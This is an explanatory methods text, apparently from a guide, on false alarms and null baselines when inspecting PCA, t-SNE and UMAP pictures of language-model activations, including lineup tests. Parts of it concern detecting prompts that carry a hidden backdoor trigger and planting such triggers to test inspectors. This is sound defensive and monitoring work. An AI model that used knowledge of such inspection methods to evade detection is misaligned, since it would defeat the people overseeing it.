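A published UMAP picture from All of Us, a research programme that aims to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States, shows how such pictures can mislead. Each dot represents one volunteer's genome, and its colour shows the person's self-reported race. The dots seem to form distinct clusters that largely match the colours.

*Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (Nylund, Correll and Padilla, 2026) summarizes the criticism that followed. Some critics objected that the picture falsely implied that biology determines race. Others said that it oversimplified both genetic ancestry and the way societies construct racial categories. Nylund and colleagues regard the apparently well-defined clusters as an artifact of UMAP, and point out that the picture did not show how far readers could trust the positions of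 the dots.

The clusters may partly reflect real differences. Genomes vary with ancestry, and ancestry is related to how people describe their race, so even an accurate picture would not mix the colours evenly. The empty space between the clusters is probably the most misleading part, because it suggests sharp boundaries between groups of people. UMAP readily produces such gaps, and Nylund and colleagues did not measure how much of the separation it had added here.

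The colours probably made the problem worse, because many readers already had an idea of what the groups were and the picture seemed to confirm it. An inspector who colours activations by the source of each prompt runs a similar risk, because an exaggerated gap between two colours looks like evidence that the network treats the two sources as entirely different. We can't tell from this case how many readers were misled, because the critics objected to what the picture implied but did not test what people concluded from it.

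### What happens with 160 pictures

An inspector rarely looks at only one picture. Plotting each of a network's 32 layers at five settings of the projection method gives 32 × 5 = 160 pictures. If all of them are normal and the inspector wrongly flags 5% of normal pictures, the expected number of false flags is 160 × 0.05 = 8. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁶⁰, or 99.97%.

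Even a real anomaly could be hard to pick out among these false flags. Suppose one layer contains an anomaly that is visible at all five settings. The inspector would raise five correct flags and, on average, almost eight false ones from the other 155 pictures.

Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues (2016) warn in *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* that exploration tools let people test many hypotheses with a few clicks, usually without realizing it. They propose building a correction for the number of tests into the tools. For 160 pictures, the simplest correction would divide 5% by 160, so the inspector could raise a false alarm on only about 0.03% of ordinary pictures. People can set that threshold in a statistical test but not when judging pictures by eye.

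The number of false reports also depends on how many kinds of pattern an inspector looks for in each picture. Savvides, Henelius and colleagues (2023) distinguish comparisons between views from comparisons within a single view in *Visual Data Exploration as a Statistical Testing Procedure*. An inspector might react to a clump, a gap, a distant dot or an uneven mix of colours in one projection. If each of these has an independent 5% chance of appearing by accident, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Over 160 pictures, the inspector would falsely flag about 30, compared with 8 if they looked for only one of these patterns.

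Real pictures are correlated, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and the five settings all use the same data. This doesn't change the average number of false flags, but it makes them come in groups. In the extreme case, all five pictures of a layer would show the same accidental pattern. The inspector would still expect eight false flags, but from only one or two layers, and would have a 19% chance of seeing none. Someone who found a pattern would see it at every setting, and could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation.

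Nylund and colleagues ran UMAP 1,000 times on points from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution. The runs agreed so closely that their combined picture was almost identical to a single run, yet it showed dense and sparse areas that the distribution does not have. A pattern that appears in every run may therefore still be noise.

Choosing among the pictures also makes a false report more likely. If each of the five settings has an independent 5% chance of producing a false island, an inspector who keeps only the picture with the clearest islands has a 23% chance of keeping one with a false island. A colleague who sees only that picture cannot tell that it was chosen from five.

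### How far these results apply to activations

No published experiment appears to measure how often people report anomalies that are not there when they inspect projections of activations. The experiments by Xia and colleagues and by Heulot and colleagues come closest, but neither gives a false alarm rate for pictures that contain no anomalies.

Zgraggen's figure of 73% can't be used as the false-report rate for pictures of activations. The students used charts that displayed the data correctly, so all their false discoveries came from chance and from how they read the charts. A projection adds spurious structure, which could raise the rate. But a collection of 10,000 activations may be large enough to remove many of the chance differences that misled the students. The rate also depends on the share of patterns that are real, and abnormal inputs may be much rarer than the relationships built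 into the students' data.

Experience could make false reports more or less common. An inspector who has seen hundreds of activation pictures may know that first tokens form their own group, and so not flag them. But the inspector may also have firm expectations about what a normal layer looks like, and see an anomaly whenever a new model doesn't match them. None of the experiments included people with this experience.

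The warnings about how people work probably apply to inspectors better than the numbers do, because inspectors also make unrecorded comparisons, look at pictures one after another and choose settings that give clear clusters. The 5% rate in the calculation with 160 pictures was an assumption. Sarma's participants made worse decisions than they would have by following uncorrected tests. If inspectors respond to dots in the same way, their real rate could well be higher than 5%.

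## What should a suspicious picture be compared with?

Whether an island of dots is surprising depends on how often the same method draws such islands when there is nothing to find. An inspector can check this by making null data, which are built to lack the structure in question, and plotting them in the same way as the real activations. *Comparing Surrogates to Evaluate Precisely Timed Higher-Order Spike Correlations* (Stella, Bouss and colleagues, 2022) discusses the same technique for recordings of nerve cells. When no formula is available for a null hypothesis, researchers can implement it by altering the data to destroy one feature. One of the main challenges is to leave the other features unchanged.

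An inspector can make null data from activations in many ways. A picture can look very different from some kinds of null data even if the network and its inputs are normal, so the result of the comparison depends heavily on which kind the inspector chooses.

### The same steps for real and null data

Null data have to go through every step used to make the suspicious picture. If the inspector reduced 10,000 activations to 50 dimensions with PCA and then ran t-SNE at a perplexity of 30, each null dataset needs 10,000 points and the same two steps. The alteration that produces the null data also has to come before the projection. Shuffling the finished dots' positions would remove any clumps that t-SNE had created, so the real picture would look exceptional because of its artifacts.

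An inspector who tried five settings and kept the picture with the clearest island should do the same for each null dataset, because choosing a picture is also part of the analysis.

To compare the pictures numerically, the inspector needs a statistic T, such as the width of the gap around the most isolated island. In each null picture, T has to describe that picture's own most isolated island, wherever it lies, because the inspector picked the real island in the same way. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, give the standard formula for B null datasets:

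p = (1 + number of null datasets with T at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

If the real island is more isolated than any island in the 19 null pictures, p is (0 + 1)/(19 + 1), or 5%. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level, however few null pictures are used.

Null datasets can also be used to test the 160 pictures from 32 layers and five settings together. For each of 19 null datasets covering all the layers, the inspector makes all 160 pictures and records only the largest T. If the largest T among the real pictures is higher than all 19 of these, p is 5% for the entire search. This takes 3,040 null pictures, while testing each picture separately at a level of 5%/160 would take 3,199 null datasets per picture, or more than half a million null pictures. The combined test requires T to be comparable across layers and settings.

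### Shuffling each coordinate

Suppose the activations form a table with one row per input and one column per coordinate. The simplest way to make null data is to shuffle each column separately. This keeps each coordinate's values, and therefore its average, variance and extremes, but removes all relationships between coordinates.

Statisticians use this shuffle in parallel analysis, Horn's 1965 method for deciding how many components of a dataset to keep. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) calls it one of the most popular methods for the purpose. The version in *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) makes 19 shuffled tables by default. It keeps the first component if the data vary more along it than any shuffled table varies along its own first component. It then tests the later components in turn in the same way, and stops at the first failure.

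A difference from the shuffled baseline shows only that the coordinates are related, which is a very weak finding. For example, suppose two coordinates both increase with prompt length, and five prompts have the values (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 5). One shuffle of the second column gives (1, 4), (2, 1), (3, 5), (4, 2) and (5, 3). The first principal component accounts for 100% of the variance in the real data and 55% in the shuffled data. Only two of the 120 possible orders of the second column put the points on a straight line, so p is about 1.7%. The result is significant by the usual standard, but it reflects only that some prompts are longer than others.

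With thousands of coordinates, the difference is even larger. Suppose 10,000 activations form a single cloud, without groups or outliers, that varies equally in 20 directions of a 4,096-dimensional space. The first two principal components hold about 10% of the variance. After shuffling, they hold about 0.13% if all coordinates have similar variances. The spread of the distances also falls from around 16% to 1% of the typical distance. The real data would therefore differ from every shuffled version.

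The coordinates of real activations are almost always related, because training makes many of them respond to the same properties of the input. An inspector can therefore predict, before looking at any picture, that real activations will differ from random data with unrelated coordinates, so finding this difference is not evidence of an anomaly.

Some patterns remain after the shuffle, however. In the earlier example of massive activations, ten activations from first tokens had a value of 8,000 in one coordinate. Shuffling moves these ten values to other rows, and the PCA plot again shows ten dots at one edge and a tiny clump elsewhere. The inspector would learn that the pattern comes from a single coordinate, not from a relationship between several.

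Such a coordinate can also make parallel analysis miss every other component. The first component would be about equally strong in the real and shuffled data, so it could fail the test, and the procedure would stop before testing the others. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) notes more generally that existing versions of the method are sensitive to large signals.

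### Gaussian data with the same covariance

A stricter baseline keeps the relationships between pairs of coordinates. The inspector draws new points from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the activations. These points form a single cloud, stretched in the same directions as the real data, but without any clusters, gaps, curves or unusually distant points that the real data may have.

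This comparison removes the false alarm in the example with five prompts. The two coordinates have a correlation of 1, so the simulated points also lie on a straight line. Simulated versions of the 20-directional cloud would also look like the original.

SigClust, a test that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2008, checks whether clusters are real by comparing the data with simulated Gaussian datasets. As *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) describes, the software divides the data into the two tightest clusters it can find and calculates a cluster index, the variation within the clusters as a share of the total variation. It then does the same for hundreds or thousands of simulated datasets. If the real index is lower than almost all the simulated ones, the clusters are tighter than chance would explain.

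The simulation is necessary because cutting any cloud in half makes it look clustered. If a Gaussian cloud varies along only one direction, cutting it in the middle gives an index of 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, so the division appears to explain 64% of the variation even though the data has no groups.

The covariance of 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million separate entries, too many to estimate well from a few thousand activations. SigClust avoids part of this problem because its index doesn't change when the whole cloud rotates or shifts, so it needs only the variances along the principal components, at most 4,096 numbers. Even these are hard to estimate in high dimensions, and *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) cites a correction from 2015 that improves the estimates and the test's ability to detect clusters. t-SNE also works from distances, so a rotation wouldn't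 matter for its null pictures either.

A difference from the Gaussian baseline shows only that the activations don't form a single Gaussian cloud, which can have many ordinary causes. For example, the coordinate with ten values of 8,000 has a standard deviation of about 253. The largest of 10,000 simulated Gaussian values with that standard deviation would typically be around 1,000, so the ten first tokens would look extremely abnormal even though they are ordinary.

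*Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (Helgeson and Bair, 2016) replaces the Gaussian with a distribution that has a single peak but can otherwise follow the shape of the data. This makes a long tail less likely to be mistaken for a cluster. But the activations from a set of prompts about cooking and tax law could easily have two peaks, so even a correct finding of two clusters wouldn't show that anything was wrong.

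Drawing each simulated activation independently causes a further problem if the inspector plots activations in token order. The simulated activations won't change gradually from one token to the next, so the smooth curves that PCA produces from a random walk would look significant by comparison. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with recordings over time. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* explains that shuffling time points preserves a recording's dimensionality but not its smoothness, while shuffling the experimental conditions does the reverse.

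Elsayed and Cunningham developed a method for generating comparison data that matches a recording's averages and correlations across time, neurons and conditions together. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* applies it to recordings from people with paralysis, to check whether rotating patterns in their brain activity go beyond what these averages and correlations would produce. For a language model, token position, coordinate and prompt would replace time, neurons and conditions.

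### Shuffling the labels

If the dots have labels, such as the topic or source of each prompt, the inspector can shuffle the labels. The activations stay the same, but they lose their connection with the labels.

PCA, t-SNE and UMAP normally ignore labels, so shuffling the labels changes only the colours of the dots, and a thousand shuffles take almost no time. If the projection uses the labels, the inspector has to recalculate it after every shuffle, because such a projection can separate the dots into groups even when their labels are random.

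If the colours are more separated in the real picture than in pictures with shuffled labels, the labels are related to the positions of the dots. This is the right check for a flag such as "the isolated dots all come from the same topic". But it can't show whether an island is real, because every shuffled picture contains the same island.

Shuffling also assumes that the inputs are independent. Suppose half of all prompts have the label "suspicious", and an island consists of 20 near-copies of one suspicious prompt. The copies share a label because they are copies, but in a large collection, a shuffle would give all 20 this label only about once in a million attempts, so the match would look like strong evidence. The inspector could avoid this error by shuffling the labels of whole families of similar prompts, so that the 20 copies count as one observation.

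### A network with random weights

Another baseline is a network with the same architecture but random weights. The inspector feeds it the same prompts and plots the activations of the same layer. This network has learned nothing, so if the same island appears, the prompts, their division into tokens or the architecture must be enough to produce it.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network's decision. They compared maps from trained networks with maps made after replacing the networks' weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back to the input. The Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM maps hardly changed, so they could not have shown what the networks had learned.

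The experiment also showed that comparing maps by eye can be unreliable. In maps made with a method called integrated gradients, a bird was still recognizable after several blocks of the network had been given random weights. But the rank correlation with the original map, which takes account of whether each part counts for or against the decision, had dropped to zero almost immediately.

Whether a saliency method fails a sanity check depends partly on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the checks with specially designed images containing more than one object, and guided backpropagation passed.

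More recent work has used random weights to test sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many simpler features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that automated scores for how easily these features can be explained were often similar for trained and random language models. The features themselves differed more. In random networks, they tended to respond to just one or a few tokens and did not become more complex in later layers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the network but fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

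How the random weights are chosen also matters. Heap and colleagues gave each random weight matrix the same mean and variance as its trained counterpart. This produced results closer to the trained model's than the model's initial weights did, perhaps because training changes the overall size of the weights. An inspector who compares a trained network with a freshly initialized one could therefore mistake a difference in scale for something the network had learned.

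### The dead salmon study

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

Méloux and colleagues created a similar case by replacing all the weights of BERT, a language model from Google, with random ones. They fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations of the tokens in each sentence. They calculated the principal components of these averages at each layer and correlated them with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Some of the correlations were significant at the 5% level, although the network with random weights had not been trained.

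With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 between a component and sentiment is significant at the 0.05 level, although the component then accounts for only 1.3% of the variation in sentiment. Someone who tested ten components in each of 12 layers would expect about six such results by chance. The researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, and they don't expect these correlations to remain significant after a correction.

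They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict sentiment from the activations. It did better than chance on sentences outside its training data. This result is harder to dismiss as coincidence. Words such as "awful" and "wonderful" produce different activations even in a random network, so a probe can have real differences to learn from.

The paper's appendix proposes a test for such cases. The researchers applied the same analysis to a trained network and 100 random ones, then calculated a p-value with the formula above. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/101, or about 1%, and a result is significant at the 5% level if at most four random networks do at least as well as the trained one.

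The sentiment test used 1,000 sentences, with a probe trained on each layer of BERT. The probes were much more accurate than random guessing at every layer, but at no layer was their accuracy statistically distinguishable from that of probes on the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks increased in the later layers and a more sensitive test might have detected it.

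The test on parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, used 500 sentences. Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and their advantage over those networks was much smaller than their advantage over simple guessing.

The third test used Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token, and randomized only the later parts of the network. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% at the last layer. The final layers of the trained network did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations of the random results.

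### What random networks can and cannot rule out

Méloux and colleagues consider this kind of test a low bar, because passing it shows only that an untrained network would be unlikely to give the same result. Several incompatible explanations may still fit the trained network equally well. Méloux and colleagues also exclude exploratory work from their wider framework, because it aims to generate hypotheses, not test them. An unexplained anomaly flag is closer to a hypothesis than to a finding.

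Other possible null models include partly trained networks and random rotations of the activations. However, rotations are useless for checking a projection because they leave all distances unchanged. As a result, t-SNE computes the same pairwise similarities, and PCA produces the same picture apart from possible reflections.

A more basic objection to using random networks as a comparison is that they carry real information about their inputs. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that much of the information about parts of speech is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers. Heap and colleagues raise the possibility that random networks preserve or even amplify structure in the input, in which case sparse autoencoders might be describing it correctly. In one of their controls, they gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that the same word no longer had a consistent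 representation. The scores fell nearly to chance, which supports the idea that the inputs matter.

An island that appears in both the trained and the random network may still be abnormal. If some prompts contain a strange string of characters that acts as a hidden trigger, a random network may well separate them too, because their tokens differ from those in the other prompts. The match shows that the island doesn't depend on learning, but an inspector still has reason to examine the prompts.

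A difference between a trained network and a random one is not necessarily suspicious. For example, the trained network might group cities by location, which is an ordinary result of training.

### A second sample of ordinary inputs

The inspector can also keep the network and change the inputs. Suppose they have plotted 200 suspicious prompts together with a reference sample of 2,000 ordinary ones. They then repeat the projection 19 times, each time replacing the suspicious prompts with 200 new ordinary ones. In each picture, T describes the most isolated island among the 200 added prompts. If the suspicious prompts were ordinary, they would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the highest of the 20 values.

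This baseline preserves almost everything normal for the network, including related coordinates, massive activations and groups of first tokens. The projection method can also create artifacts just as easily in any of the 20 pictures. The null pictures lack only whatever distinguishes the suspicious prompts from ordinary ones.

Suspicious prompts may form a separate cluster in the picture only because they are longer or use an unusual template. The ordinary prompts they are compared with should therefore match them in length, format, language and number of near-copies. The cleaned versions of malicious prompts in *False Sense of Security* are a good example of matched prompts.

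The inspector also needs a reliable source of ordinary inputs. If 0.1% of the prompts in that source are abnormal, a random sample of 500 has a 39% chance of containing at least one. One stray prompt would probably do little harm, but a common problem could make the comparison useless. If 1% of incoming prompts contain a hidden trigger, and the inspector uses another random batch of incoming prompts as the reference, both pictures would show the same island and it would look normal. Prompts from before the suspected problem began would be a better reference.

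Even a perfect sample of ordinary inputs can't reveal a fault that affects every input, because the null pictures would contain the fault too. To find it, the inspector would need activations from another network, such as an earlier version of the same model.

### The baseline that answers the inspector's question

Suppose an inspector plots 10,000 prompts with UMAP and sees an island of 300 dots. Those 300 prompts could contain ordinary tables or a hidden trigger. For each case, the table shows the most likely result of each comparison, assuming that the reference sample contains the usual share of prompts with tables and no triggers. The labels record whether a prompt contains the string shared by the island's prompts.

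| Baseline | Ordinary tables | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates shuffled | Real picture differs | Real picture differs |
| Gaussian data | Real picture differs | Real picture differs |
| Labels shuffled | Real picture differs | Real picture differs |
| Random weights | Similar island | Similar island |
| Second ordinary sample | Similar island | Real picture differs |

Comparisons with shuffled coordinates, Gaussian data and shuffled labels would all support the flag in both cases, though it is false in one of them. A comparison with a random network might lead the inspector to dismiss both flags, including the correct one. Only the second ordinary sample distinguishes the two cases, because it tests what the inspector wants to know, which is whether these inputs are unusual for this network. The other comparisons test whether the activations have structure, whether that structure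 matches a label, or whether it depends on training.

The baselines that take less work are still useful for rejecting weak flags. If Gaussian data with the same covariance regularly produce islands as isolated as the one in the real data, the picture is no reason to suspect an anomaly, and the inspector doesn't need to collect more prompts. But this doesn't prove that the inputs are normal, because t-SNE can hide real outliers, as it did with most of the frauds.

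## How does a blind lineup test what an inspector sees?

Comparing a picture with null data requires a measure of how odd each picture looks. The width of the gap around an island is easy to calculate, but an inspector's impression that something looks wrong is not. A lineup relies on viewers to judge the oddness instead. The organizer hides the real picture among null pictures and asks someone who has never seen it to pick the one that looks most different. If people pick the real picture much more often than they would by guessing, it must differ visibly from the null data.

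### The Rorschach and the lineup

Andreas Buja and colleagues proposed two protocols in 2009. In one, the Rorschach protocol, named after the inkblot test, people look only at null plots to learn how much structure chance can produce. In the lecture slides *Data Visualization*, Cook (2015) advises people to ask what they would see if nothing were happening. An inspector could make 20 t-SNE pictures of null data with the usual settings and count how many contain an island or a gap.

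Practice alone may not make people more accurate, though. *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (Majumder, Hofmann and Cook, 2014) examined three experiments in which online workers each judged ten lineups. The workers became faster, but hardly more accurate. This is a reason not to assume that looking at many plots is enough, although the experiments didn't test the Rorschach protocol.

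The second protocol is the lineup, which places the real plot at a random position among null plots, usually 19 of them. In *Map Line-ups*, Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2014) show readers six maps of cancer deaths in Texas. Five are simulations in which deaths have no spatial pattern, and readers have to find the real one. They tell readers that a correct choice is formal statistical evidence of a spatial pattern. But a random guess among six maps is right one time in six, so one reader's correct choice is weak evidence. With 20 plots, the chance falls to one in 20, which matches the usual significance level of 5%.

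### Running a lineup on activations

An inspector can turn the earlier comparison of 200 suspicious prompts with batches of ordinary ones into a lineup. Suppose the inspector wants to know whether the suspicious prompts look unusual in a UMAP picture of one layer. The null hypothesis is that they are like ordinary prompts. The lineup would take six steps.

1. Write down the null hypothesis and all settings, including the number of neighbours and the starting positions.
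2. Make 20 pictures as before, one with the suspicious prompts and 19 with matching batches of ordinary prompts, each projected together with the same reference sample.
3. Draw all the pictures with the same size and dot style, and highlight the 200 added prompts in the same colour. Leave out titles, labels and anything else that hints at the subject.
4. Have software put the real picture at a random position and keep that position secret.
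5. Ask each observer separately which picture is the most different, what makes it different and how confident they are.
6. Count how many observers picked the real picture.

The question in step 5 should be general. If the inspector has already noticed an island in the real picture, asking "Which picture has the most isolated island?" would direct observers to the feature that made it stand out. Majumder and colleagues explain that a general question makes the test account for every kind of pattern someone could have noticed. A specific question is fair only if the inspector chose it before seeing the real picture.

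Observers don't need statistical training. In *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models*, Loy, Hofmann and Cook (2017) used online workers and suggest that colleagues could also be observers, as long as they judge independently. But an observer must not have seen the real picture before. Someone who recognizes it can pick it even if it looks no stranger than the others, so their chance of picking it is no longer 1 in 20 under the null hypothesis. For the same reason, Loy and colleagues never showed a participant two lineups containing the same data.

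The inspector who raised a flag therefore can't judge a lineup of the same picture. To avoid this problem, software can build the lineup before anyone looks at the real picture. Loy and colleagues recommend routinely using this approach instead of single plots, with outside observers for critical decisions. The inspector can also collect new suspicious prompts and build a new lineup from them. Remembering the first picture then gives no unfair advantage, unless the new prompts are near-copies of the old ones.

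Each new lineup gives the inspector another 1 in 20 chance of picking the real picture by luck, so looking at many pictures can still produce false anomaly reports.

### When every picture shows the pattern

Lineups are especially useful when the method of analysis itself produces patterns. Loy and colleagues give an example with radon measurements from 919 homes in Minnesota. Their statistical model assumed that certain differences between counties follow a Gaussian distribution. If they do, the points in the plot used to check this should lie close to a straight line. The points strayed from the line, and a standard test rejected the assumption with a p-value of 0.0004.

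The same test rejected 16 of the 19 null plots, although the researchers had simulated those with Gaussian differences. Fitting the model had distorted all 20 plots. None of the 65 people who looked at the lineup picked the real plot. Someone who had seen only that plot would probably have reported a problem, just as someone who sees a single t-SNE picture may report a clump that t-SNE also produces from noise.

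The wasp picture mentioned earlier is a similar case. It uses data from a 2010 study by Toth and colleagues on gene activity in the brains of paper wasps, and shows 48 wasps in four groups of 12: queens, workers, foundresses (which start new nests) and gynes (future queens). Cook shows that the groups can look clearly separated with just 40 randomly chosen gene probes, each of which measures the activity of a gene. Linear discriminant analysis combined the 40 measurements into the two weighted sums that best separate the groups, and the picture plots these sums.

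To make the null plots, the researchers shuffled the group labels among the wasps and searched again for the best separation. The groups in the real plot were no more distinct than the groups with random labels. In *Using visual statistical inference to better understand random class separations*, Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues (2015) conclude that the separation reported in the published study was not real. Amy Toth, the lead author of the original study, is a co-author of their paper.

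The separation appears because there are almost as many measurements (40) as wasps (48). Suppose each wasp had 40 random numbers instead, and someone fitted a weighted sum of them to distinguish queens from all other wasps. On average, this sum would still account for 40/47, or 85%, of the variation in the label.

The lineup shows that this picture is no evidence of a difference in gene activity between the four kinds of wasp, though they may still differ. The groups are visibly apart in all 20 plots, so people didn't imagine the separation. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (Mason, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) cites this lineup as an example of noise producing an interesting pattern.

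Real differences can be hard to find among such patterns. In an appendix, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues consider two groups of 15 points drawn from Gaussian noise. They add up the absolute differences between the group averages in each dimension. Every dimension contributes about 0.29 by chance. If the groups really differ by 6 units in one dimension, the expected total rises by 5.7 in any number of dimensions. But the total's random variation grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, so by these formulas the real difference amounts to 5.8 standard deviations of the noise in 20 dimensions, 2.6 in 100 and only 0.4 in 4,096.

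Majumder and colleagues analysed an experiment in which observers had the same difficulty with this kind of data. Online workers had to pick the plot with the most separation between coloured groups. The researchers' estimates imply that a typical worker had a 15% chance of picking the real plot in a lineup of average difficulty, compared with 5% for guessing. The chance rose to 83% for a lineup one standard deviation easier than average and fell to less than 1% for one that was one standard deviation harder. The low chance at average difficulty is partly to be expected if some of the lineups had little or no real difference to find.

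### How many picks count as evidence

Suppose K observers look at lineups of m plots, and x of them pick the real one. If each observer had an independent chance of 1/m of picking it, the probability of at least x correct picks would be

P(X ≥ x) = Σ C(K, i) · (1/m)ⁱ · (1 − 1/m)^(K−i), summed from i = x to K,

where C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i observers out of K. This probability is the p-value. Cook lists values for lineups of 20 plots, including these:

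| Observers | Correct picks | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2262 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.0226 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.0012 |

The chance that at least two of five people pick the real picture by guessing is 1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴, which subtracts the chances of no correct pick and of exactly one. One correct pick out of five is weak evidence, because there is a 23% chance that at least one of five people guesses right. An inspector who reports that a colleague found the real picture therefore also has to report how many people were asked.

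More observers also increase the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose each observer has a one-third chance of picking the real plot, which is close to the average in the experiments that Majumder and colleagues analysed. With five observers, at least two must pick it for significance at the 5% level, and this happens 54% of the time. With 20 observers, at least four must pick it, which happens 94% of the time.

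### Observers who share the same null plots

The formula assumes that the observers' choices are independent, but people who look at the same 20 plots tend to notice the same ones. In the radon lineup, 29 of the 65 observers picked the same null plot. If the null hypothesis is true, the real plot is as likely as any other to be the one that stands out, and many observers may then pick it.

If observers always agreed on which plot looks strangest, the real plot would have a 1 in 20 chance of being that plot under the null hypothesis, so all the observers would pick it 5% of the time. Asking 73 people would then provide no more evidence than asking one. Real observers agree much less, so the correct p-value lies between 5% and the formula's result.

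Loy and colleagues used a lineup about 65 London schools to show how large the difference can be. Each school appeared as a line relating its pupils' earlier reading scores to their later exam results. The null plots showed simulated data in which the lines had the same underlying slope at every school. Of 73 observers, 11 picked the real plot (an appendix table gives 10 of 68 for the same lineup). The formula for independent observers gives a p-value of 0.00098. After correcting for the shared plots, the researchers reported 0.0171, which is about 17 times as large.

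Another lineup placed the actual 2012 US presidential election result among results simulated from the last polls, and 12 of 72 observers picked the real one. The simple formula gives a p-value of 0.0002, while Majumder and colleagues report a corrected value of 0.0077. The result is significant either way, but a borderline result might not be significant after the correction. The p-values in Cook's list for two or more correct picks are also too low if all the observers see the same null plots.

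Loy and colleagues also tested how much the choice of null plots affects whether observers pick the real plot. They combined each real plot with five different sets of 19 null plots and showed each set to different people. For each set, the table gives the number of observers who picked the real plot, out of all who saw that set.

| Real plot and null model | Correct picks for each set | Combined p-value |
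|---|---|---|
| London schools, equally steep lines in null plots | 10/68, 7/65, 8/61, 13/61, 6/66 | 0.0022 |
| London schools, steepness varies in null plots | 0/64, 7/75, 11/76, 0/69, 0/60 | 0.42 |
| Simulated data with too many extreme values, none in null model | 26/63, 48/75, 0/59, 11/56, 6/69 | under 0.0001 |

In the first row, only two of the five sets gave a significant result by themselves. The second row appears to contain a false alarm. In one set, 11 of 76 observers picked the real plot, which would be significant by itself, but nobody picked it in three of the other sets. In the last row, the researchers had built a real difference into the data, and most observers found it with one set of null plots but none did with another. An inspector who uses a single set could reach any of these conclusions.

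In *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read*, Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues (2018) recommend using many observers and showing them different null plots. They call this a partial solution. The null plots no longer influence everyone in the same way, but they all still see the same real plot, which may look striking by chance.

### What affects the observers' accuracy

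Majumder and colleagues combined ten experiments with 2,321 participants, most of them from the United States and India. How often people picked the real plot depended mainly on the lineup, because some real plots were obvious and others looked just like the null plots. Personal characteristics made little difference by comparison. For a lineup of average difficulty, their statistical model predicted a success rate of 37.6% for a young American woman with a graduate degree and 33.6% for one with at most a high school education. Gender had no significant effect.

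People differed in skill. In an experiment with box plots and similar charts, the estimates imply that someone one standard deviation above average in skill would pick the real plot from a typical lineup 66% of the time, compared with 25% for someone one standard deviation below average. A small group of colleagues could easily be better or worse at this than average.

The position of the real plot had no significant effect in an experiment with 111 people. But each combination of position and null plots received at most about ten answers, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Putting the real plot at a random position protects against bias either way.

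The way the plots are drawn can greatly affect how often observers pick out the real one. Loy and colleagues showed the same measurements of medical filters as box plots and as individual dots. With box plots, 23 of 61 observers picked the real plot, but with dots, only one of 71 did. The size and transparency of the dots in a t-SNE or UMAP picture could have a similar effect, since a few isolated dots are easy to overlook if they are small and pale. None of the ten experiments tested t-SNE or UMAP, so their success rates are only a rough guide to how well inspectors would do.

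In their 2018 paper, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues test several ways to calculate how hard a lineup is before anyone judges it. The simplest divides each plot into a grid, counts the dots in each cell and adds up the squared differences between the counts of two plots. The distance between the plots is the square root of that sum. If four cells contain 4, 0, 1 and 3 dots in one plot and 2 each in the other, the sum is 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10 and the distance is about 3.2. A lineup should be easy if the real plot is much farther from the null plots than they are from one another.

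This measure worked fairly well for most of the plots the researchers tried, but it is a poor choice for t-SNE and UMAP. Both can produce the same arrangement at different angles, and rotating a picture by 90 degrees changes the counts without changing any cluster. The researchers also tested distances based on the separation between groups, which don't have this problem. But a calculated distance captures only the differences its designer thought of, and people may notice others.

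### Reading the result

A lineup tests one null hypothesis, so a correct pick means little if the null plots are a poor comparison, such as plots of shuffled coordinates. Adding observers would make the result more statistically significant but wouldn't fix the poor comparison.

If nobody picks the real picture, the prompts may still be abnormal. The observers may have been careless, the drawing may have hidden the difference, or a null plot may have looked even stranger by chance. The projection may also have hidden the anomaly, as t-SNE did with most of the frauds. An inspector can check the first two possibilities by adding lineups with a known anomaly, such as prompts with a planted trigger. If observers rarely find the known anomaly, their failure to pick the suspicious picture is only weak evidence that the prompts are normal.

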